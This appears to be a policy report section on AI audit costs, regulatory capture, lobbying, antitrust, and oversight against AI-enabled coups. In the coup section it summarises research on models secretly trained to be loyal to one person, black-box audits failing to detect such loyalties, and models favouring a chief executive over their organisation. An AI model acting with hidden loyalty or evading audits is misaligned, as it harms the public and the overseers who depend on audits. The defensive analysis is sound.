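Suppose an audit costs $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues estimate for moderate assurance. A developer with $100 million in annual revenue would spend 1% of it on the audit. Anthropic, at its November 2026 revenue rate of $81 billion a year, would spend about a thousandth of one percent. The smaller company's share is 810 times as large, and that ratio stays the same whatever the audit costs. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on estimates of what AI laws cost, which AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls "notoriously unreliable". Staff time adds to the smaller company's disadvantage. If an auditor's questions occupy two engineers full-time, a company of 40 people loses a twentieth of its staff.

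However, these costs are unlikely to keep anyone out of the frontier, because training costs so much more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a single training programme at the 2026 frontier costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of $1–3 billion per model by late 2027. A $1 million audit would add about a third of one percent to the cost of a $300 million programme. An economist interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* said that the idea of regulation as a barrier to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The idea applies better to companies that train smaller models or adapt existing ones.

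There is some evidence from elsewhere in the technology industry that regulation can increase concentration. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce in May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied how the GDPR affected websites' choice of vendors, the outside companies that supply services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018, they visited more than 27,000 popular websites while appearing to be in France and recorded which vendors each site used.

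A week after enforcement began, websites had 15% fewer ties to vendors. They mostly kept the biggest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. By the end of the year, both changes had disappeared in the market as a whole, but advertising, which regulators had scrutinised most, was still 6.3% more concentrated.

This supports the argument about fixed costs only indirectly, because Johnson and colleagues measured which vendors websites chose, not what vendors spent on compliance. Websites may have favoured large vendors because those vendors had better products or seemed less likely to cause legal trouble. The rebound is also hard to interpret because vendor use had already been growing for years. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may also have returned to their old habits once they saw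 that nobody was enforcing the law.

Other studies of the GDPR found fairly small costs overall. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews estimates that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% and that firms' production costs rose by 0.1% to 0.6%. According to the paper, the most robust finding is that small firms bore the costs and large firms benefited from the resulting concentration.

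### Exempting small companies

Legislators usually deal with this problem by exempting companies below a certain size. Illinois's audit requirement, for example, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A company just above that threshold would spend 0.2% of its revenue on a $1 million audit. That is still about 160 times Anthropic's share, but it is unlikely to ruin the company.

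Exemptions could backfire if AI customers behave like the websites that Johnson and colleagues studied. A hospital choosing between two models might prefer the developer that can show it an outside audit, which would put a small, exempt developer without one at a disadvantage. Offering exempt companies voluntary, subsidised audits would help.

A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. This matters most for slow-growing companies, since a fast-growing one will soon have enough revenue to make the cost of an audit trivial. The bigger problem with fast growth is that a company may be classified as large too late. California's SB 53 classifies developers by their revenue in the previous year. Anthropic took in about seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. A developer whose revenue grew sevenfold in a year, from $400 million to $2.8 billion, would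 count as small for the whole of the second year.

A company's size is also a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised the state before it passed SB 53, warned that thresholds based on a developer's size could miss important companies like China's DeepSeek. It preferred training compute to most alternatives but advised against using it alone, because algorithms become more efficient and compute doesn't measure how many people use a model. The Chamber of Progress similarly argues that thresholds based on the cost of compute could catch harmless systems and miss smaller, riskier ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

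Brundage and colleagues think any threshold for audits should be easy to change, and suggest that expert regulators could be allowed to grant exemptions quickly. That would correct mistakes faster than a legislature could. But it would also give companies a reason to lobby for exemptions, and the largest companies have the most lobbyists.

Koivula and Tlaie propose charging for audits in proportion to a company's spending. This would remove much of the disadvantage to small developers without exempting anyone, though small developers would still lose staff time to the audits.

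### How companies influence the rules

Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established companies seek strict rules, such as licensing requirements, that keep out competitors. Wei and colleagues use a broader definition that also includes companies weakening the rules. They count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about, so lobbying that leads to a good law doesn't qualify.

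Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of those thought developers weren't yet trying to do so. Most did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy. But they were speaking before any state had passed a law on frontier AI, so they had no finished rules to judge.

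Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews identified agenda-setting as an important form of influence. A company sets the agenda when it gets policymakers to focus on certain problems or to treat certain solutions as normal. Some gave the example of companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's, which could become the starting point for regulation. SB 53 later required large developers to publish and follow similar frameworks. A former congressional staffer suggested that companies might want a law based on their existing practices because it costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. Legislators may also have copied these policies simply because they were the best examples available.

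*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may turn to dominant companies for technical expertise and end up with rules that suit those companies.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on AI that businesses, universities and others sent to US federal agencies. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and legal sources. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with evidence in public comments, but the study did not cover private meetings or what the agencies did with the comments.

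Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms of capture in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, including lobbying, hiring former officials and exaggerating what AI can do. They identified 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification for these practices was that regulation stifles innovation. However, they chose 25 of the articles from a collection they had gathered on AI regulation and capture, and they counted lobbying as capture whether or not it changed a policy. Two researchers read each article separately, and in 35 cases they agreed on none of the mechanisms until they discussed the article. The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

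### Lobbying and campaign spending

Anthropic spent $2.11 million on lobbying the federal government between July and September 2026, and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Both were company records. Adding the first-half figures from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) brings the nine-month totals to $5.64 million for Anthropic and $3.75 million for OpenAI. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

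These are small sums for such companies. At its November revenue rate, Anthropic earned the equivalent of its third-quarter lobbying budget in less than 15 minutes. The figures also don't show whether the lobbying worked. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that they don't show which side a company took on each part of a bill, either.

The industry and its investors have put far more into elections, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 elections (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Meta separately announced $65 million for state-level politics (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026).

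Much of the money went to two networks with different aims. Leading the Future favours light regulation and a national law that would override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a large stake in OpenAI. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its donation must not pay for election campaigns. Even so, the donation may free up other donors' money for campaigns.

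The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, but the winner also campaigned on AI safety, so opponents of regulation gained little. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive general election race, $4.8 million for a Senate candidate in South Carolina, also failed. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

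The networks may have drawn the same conclusion. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. Spending rarely changes who wins such a seat, but it may earn the goodwill of someone almost certain to be in Congress.

Developers disagree about which rules they want, and voters have rejected some of the candidates they backed, so this record isn't simply one of the AI industry buying the rules it wants. But a company can influence the details of a bill that few voters will read even if its preferred candidates lose.

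### Why a developer might support a rule

Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported laws on outside assessment. According to CNBC, Anthropic backed California's SB 813 and AB 1405 in August 2026, and OpenAI endorsed them the day the governor signed them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that the company supported the act's provision on licensed assessors.

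Companies may have innocent reasons to support regulation. A company whose staff are worried about AI may want better oversight, and a responsible company benefits from rules that stop competitors from cutting corners. Clear rules also make planning easier. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that some companies genuinely considered public health and safety a priority. Other interviewees suspected that companies supported regulation when it embarrassed a competitor or matched what they already did.

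A company's public statements are weak evidence of its motives. Wei and colleagues report that many in the industry who publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. Better evidence would include which amendments a company asked for and whether it backed provisions that would cost it more than they cost its competitors. Its behaviour after a bad assessment would also be informative, particularly if it still supported the assessor's powers.

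By this standard, the California endorsements reveal little. Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor, and OpenAI's endorsement came too late to influence the legislature. Its support for the FRONTIER Act provision means more, because OpenAI would probably have to retain an assessor whose reports went straight to the government. But the bill would also override state laws on audits and transparency, and OpenAI prefers federal to state regulation. Its motives would be easier to judge if it supported compulsory assessors in a bill that left state laws alone. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also supported tougher state laws, which makes it less plausible that Anthropic simply prefers weak rules.

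A law's quality doesn't depend on whether the companies supporting it are sincere or self-interested. Its content and its effects on competitors therefore matter more than the companies' motives, which outsiders may never discover.

### Reassurance without change

An audit can protect a company's reputation without changing what the company does. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that as auditing spread in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, auditors came to check organisations' systems of control more than the work itself. He also argued that audits often reassured people without informing them much. Illinois's AI audit is open to this criticism, because it will test a developer's compliance and controls, not the safety of its models.

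Certification can give false reassurance, as it did at a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan. In August 2012 an Italian certification company, RINA, certified that the factory, Ali Enterprises, met SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. Western buyers could point to the certificate as evidence that conditions were acceptable. About three weeks later, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. Declan Walsh and Steven Greenhouse reported in the New York Times that locked exits and barred windows had kept many workers from escaping. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, but workers in a safe factory would have been able to get out however the fire began.

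Clothing companies tried a different approach after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Many signed a legally binding agreement with trade unions. Inspectors published their findings, factories had to make repairs, and the companies had to stop buying from any factory that refused. A good report under this agreement was more reassuring because a bad one led to repairs or lost business.

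There is little direct evidence yet that AI assessments calm lawmakers without changing companies' conduct. The closest example is the White House Accord. President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC, and signalled that he would let the companies police themselves. He might have done so without the accord, but it gave him a justification he could cite.

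Birhane and colleagues include "ethics washing" in their list of tactics, which means posing as a guardian of ethics or safety without doing anything meaningful. A company could use an assessment this way by quoting the favourable parts in its advertising and ignoring the rest. METR's published work has often had the opposite effect, embarrassing OpenAI and contradicting Anthropic. Auditors could make ethics washing harder by listing the weaknesses they found the year before and stating which ones the company has fixed.

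### Critics who want less oversight, and critics who want more

Advocates of open-weight models fear that safety rules will favour companies that keep their models closed. A developer can monitor how people use a closed model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but it cannot do either once people have downloaded the weights. If the law required both for powerful models, nobody could legally publish their weights. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture AI regulation. Meta was publishing its models' weights at the time, so it stood to lose from rules against open models.

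Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture, and their examples include statements by Andreessen Horowitz. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names the tactic in which an industry warns about capture to oppose regulation. An accusation made for selfish reasons may still be correct.

Libertarians tend to distrust regulators as much as companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because special interests could capture it. But it acknowledges that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It also warns that groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies, might press a regulator to protect them at everyone else's expense.

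Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority, which is a more concrete reason to fear a cartel. If governments later adopted its rules, smaller companies might have to use auditors that their largest competitors had approved.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects that audits are too weak. In 2023 it argued that audits could entrench large companies' power and distract from structural measures such as breaking up companies, separating cloud computing from AI development, and blocking mergers. According to PYMNTS, Amba Kak, the institute's co-director, told the Financial Times that the companies were lobbying for government support for their industry as well as against regulation. If she is right, a better audit law would address only part of their lobbying.

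Supporters of audits reply that these companies are releasing models now, and that without outside assessors only the companies would check them. The alternatives are mostly slower. An audit requirement doesn't prevent anyone from bringing an antitrust case, though it might make one seem less urgent.

### What antitrust can do

To protect competition, antitrust law lets courts block mergers, make companies sell parts of their business, and ban contracts that shut out competitors. If the evidence justified it, a court could order Amazon or Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, or stop a cloud supplier from giving its own AI models an unfair advantage. Auditors have no such powers, and even a very critical audit leaves a company with the same owners, suppliers and market share.

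But US law does not prohibit companies from being large or successful, and antitrust cases are slow and hard to win. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that a judge dismissed the case almost five years later, ruling that Meta was not a monopolist because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. Several developers compete at the AI frontier, so any one of them could make a similar defence.

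A court victory would not necessarily make AI safer either. If a judge split a developer in two, both new companies could still release dangerous models, and each might face more pressure to hurry. An auditor could at least examine what each company was building.

Antitrust and safety oversight sometimes conflict. If competing developers agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict supply, even if their motive was safety. Less ambitious cooperation can raise legal questions too. Infobae reports that OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection when competitors share information.

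A narrow antitrust exemption could let developers warn one another about security flaws or about agents that had escaped their controls, while still excluding discussion of prices, customers and release dates. Congress created a similar exemption for sharing information about cyber threats in 2015. A broad exemption would be riskier, because the largest developers could use safety as a reason to agree on how fast to compete, and smaller ones would have to accept the result. If a government wanted developers to slow down, it could set one limit for all of them, so the companies would not need permission to negotiate one in private.

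## Oversight as a check on a seizure of power

A government that can set limits for every AI developer has a good deal of power over AI and could misuse it, as could the head of a developer. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers an extreme case in which one person or a small group uses very capable AI to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think this could happen even in an established democracy.

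### Why coups have needed many people

A coup needs people to carry weapons, arrest opponents, run the ministries and keep broadcasters on air, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently capable AI could do much of this work, so a usurper would need fewer people to cooperate.

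*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* describes the same problem from the ruler's side. The most capable generals and officials are also best placed to betray a dictator, so dictators have usually preferred loyal mediocrities and governed badly as a result. AI might let dictators watch their subordinates more closely or replace them. China's Zero Trust system, for example, compared records from over 150 government databases and identified 8,700 officials as suspects in embezzlement or nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored, who had some leverage because the state still needed them.

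Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors:

1. A head of government or a military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
2. Someone at a developer trains a model to serve them secretly while it seems to work normally for everyone else. A model with this kind of hidden loyalty could pass a security test and go into service with an army. If it helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on.
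3. A small group has exclusive access to models that are far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, breaking into computers, planning or persuading people.

AI systems might favour a leader even if nobody trains them to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models that reported to a chief executive inside an organisation. The models served the chief executive's personal interests, even at the organisation's expense. A model that favours its supervisor in a business decision may still refuse to commit a crime as serious as helping with a coup. But the results suggest that a government couldn't assume its AI systems would put the institution ahead of the person in charge.

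A harmless form of exclusive access already exists. OpenAI has used an unreleased model to produce mathematical results, and outsiders have no comparable tool for attempting the same work. A similar lead in breaking into military computers would be far more dangerous.

To reduce these risks, Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt rules against using AI to seize power, and to apply them to senior executives as well as customers. Developers would also check models for hidden loyalties, disclose what their models can do, keep logs of high-stakes internal use and share access to their best systems with several institutions. Governments would set rules for their own use of AI and oversee developers more closely. They would also buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one model would not compromise every system.

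### Which kinds of oversight could detect a plan

Suppose an AI developer's chief executive and two colleagues plan to seize power. They use an internal model without safeguards to prepare, and they arrange for a model the company sells to the army to be secretly loyal to them. Outsiders' chances of noticing would depend on the kind of oversight in place.

| Oversight | What it might reveal | What it would probably miss |
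|---|---|---|
| Audit of released models | A model that will help any customer plan a coup | A well-hidden loyalty, and everything the plotters do with internal models |
| Audit of internal use | Safeguards removed for executives, unexplained computing, suspicious training data | Work that the plotters kept out of the logs |
| Reports by employees | Strange instructions, or pressure to skip a check | A plot that no honest employee encounters |
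| Shared access for several institutions | What the developer's shared models can do | The plotters' intentions, and any model they do not share |

An audit of released models is the easiest to arrange, but it would be the least useful in this case. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that tests from outside a model detected no planted loyalties when the auditor didn't know whom they served, and few when the auditor did. Checking the training data worked better. The study covered only small open models, so the result is a rough guide to frontier models, but it is still a good reason to give auditors access to training data, which a basic audit would not provide.

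Auditors also have to look for the right threat. Apollo Research can see some of OpenAI's training data, but its agreed task is to look for models that might secretly work against OpenAI. Apollo's contract does not obviously cover looking for a model that secretly works for one of OpenAI's executives.

An audit of internal use has the best chance of exposing the plot, because the preparations would take place inside the company. An auditor could check who had used the most capable models, who had turned off the safeguards and whether the company's computing use matched the work it had declared. The logs would have to be kept where executives could not order someone to delete them. METR's team at Anthropic has some of the access it would need, although nobody has announced that it is looking for signs of a coup. The team cannot see customer data, so it could not check what a government was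 doing with Claude.

California's SB 53 requires confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but its definition of that risk is poorly suited to coups. The definition covers models that commit serious crimes without meaningful human supervision and models that escape control, but a model that carefully followed a usurper's instructions might do neither.

Employees can notice things that nobody logged. But if AI does more of a developer's work, fewer people will be present to see something wrong. The law protects only some of those who report it.

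Shared access works mainly by making a coup harder. If legislators, courts and several government agencies can all use models about as good as the plotters', they can look for weaknesses in their own computer systems and get independent advice in a crisis. But every additional institution with access might misuse it or let someone steal it. Access also has to continue during a dispute with the developer, because a chief executive attempting a coup would presumably cut off the legislature first.

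Some of these protections are fairly ordinary security measures that developers could adopt now, such as requiring two people to approve the removal of safeguards, sending copies of their logs to an outside body and screening training data for signs of tampering. But nobody can yet show that a frontier model has no hidden loyalty, and researchers can't yet carry out the most demanding audits.

### The government as a possible usurper

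Most proposals for stronger oversight give information and authority to the executive branch. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, officials in the Department of Commerce would receive unredacted reports on the most capable models, and the Secretary could forbid a release. Those powers would be useful against a reckless company, but a president who wanted to stay in office illegally could use the same reports to learn which models were best at hacking. The president could also have a loyal Secretary threaten to block a company's next release unless it cooperated.

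A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) shows how much pressure a government can put on a developer. This account comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and said existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

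On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions, which would mean treating the company as essential as well as a danger to national security.

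Anthropic refused. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The administration also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with different results. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but found the broader penalties "illegal and baseless".

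On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two cases involved different laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system, while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority accepted the department's concern that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

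The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failure of the contract talks. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

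This dispute is not evidence that anyone was planning a coup. The department asked for lawful uses, and a democratic government has a good argument against letting a supplier decide how it may fight. Anthropic, which chose the restrictions, is a private company that voters cannot remove. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

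But a promise to obey the law is weak protection against officials who are willing to break the law or can decide for themselves what it means. Officials could use the same threats to demand a model for an illegal purpose. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may let the government act against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The next developer may therefore decide that refusing is too expensive. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers and that they had never raised the same concerns.

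Even when a developer keeps its restrictions, it may be unable to enforce them. Anthropic's limits on the department were purely contractual, and the company could not directly see how the department used Claude. The government version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not access the scores. Such logs could reveal an abuse only if someone outside the department's chain of command could read them.

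### Dividing oversight among institutions

The usual safeguard against an untrustworthy overseer is to have several. A developer could send reports of serious incidents to a federal agency, a congressional committee and state attorneys general at the same time, so that none of them could suppress a report alone. Having several agencies provides less protection if they all answer to the same president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies. State governments don't answer to the president, which is a reason to be wary of the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption of state laws on audits and incident reports, even if it benefits developers.

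Legislators can demand documents, question officials and refuse to fund a programme, but secrecy limits what they can do with what they learn. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not knowingly. Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong, but he could not say so. The public found out three months later from documents Edward Snowden had leaked. A committee that receives secret reports about the government's use of AI would need a lawful way to publish a warning.

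Courts can overrule the executive, but they act slowly and tend to defer to it on national security, and someone trying to seize power would probably claim an emergency. The California judgment came six months after the president's order. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with interference in military procurement during a war.

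A victory in court may also leave the government with other options. On 3 September, a week after Anthropic won in California, a Pentagon official announced that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The California ruling did not affect the designation then before the D.C. Circuit. That court may still change its decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But judicial review works only if someone knows about an abuse and can sue over it, and Anthropic knew because it was threatened openly.

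An international body could inspect developers without answering to any one government, but it would still need governments to let it in. North Korea, for example, expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors in 2002. Military uses would be particularly hard to inspect. Even the European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious existing law, exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

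Publication doesn't depend on an official's willingness to act. Governments could publish the rules their AI systems must follow and the number of times officials have obtained a model without its usual safeguards, while keeping the details of military operations secret. If that number tripled before an election, an opposition party or a newspaper could ask why.

### Whether the law should plan for this

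Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, and current AI systems cannot replace an army. Legislators might reasonably prefer to deal with harms that have already occurred, especially since a law against an imagined coup could give the government more power over developers. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* raises the further objection that AI systems need engineers and data scientists to run them, so a ruler would still depend on people who could refuse.

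But those people would be much easier to select and watch than an army, and some governments already want to automate much government work. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Both governments may fall well short. The strongest reason to act early is that a leader who already had a loyal automated army could block any new check on it.

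The risk of a coup justifies some oversight measures better than others. Secure logs, joint approval for removing safeguards and checks on training data also protect developers against spies and thieves, so they would be worth having even if nobody ever attempted a coup. An international inspectorate with authority over national armies would be much harder to justify by this risk alone.

Another objection is that slow dependence on AI, which worries Sharma and Monalisa, matters more than a sudden seizure of power. Auditors' checks for hidden loyalties would not help with slow dependence, because there may be no conspirator to catch and each system may do exactly what the government bought it to do.

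The two problems overlap, though. The more an army or a ministry relies on one model, the more anyone who controls that model could do with it. Using several suppliers and keeping enough people trained to work without AI would reduce both dangers. The Department of War had become somewhat dependent on Claude by early 2026. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the department was requiring it to keep providing Claude for up to six months, while banning other contractors from using the model on the grounds that it was a security risk.
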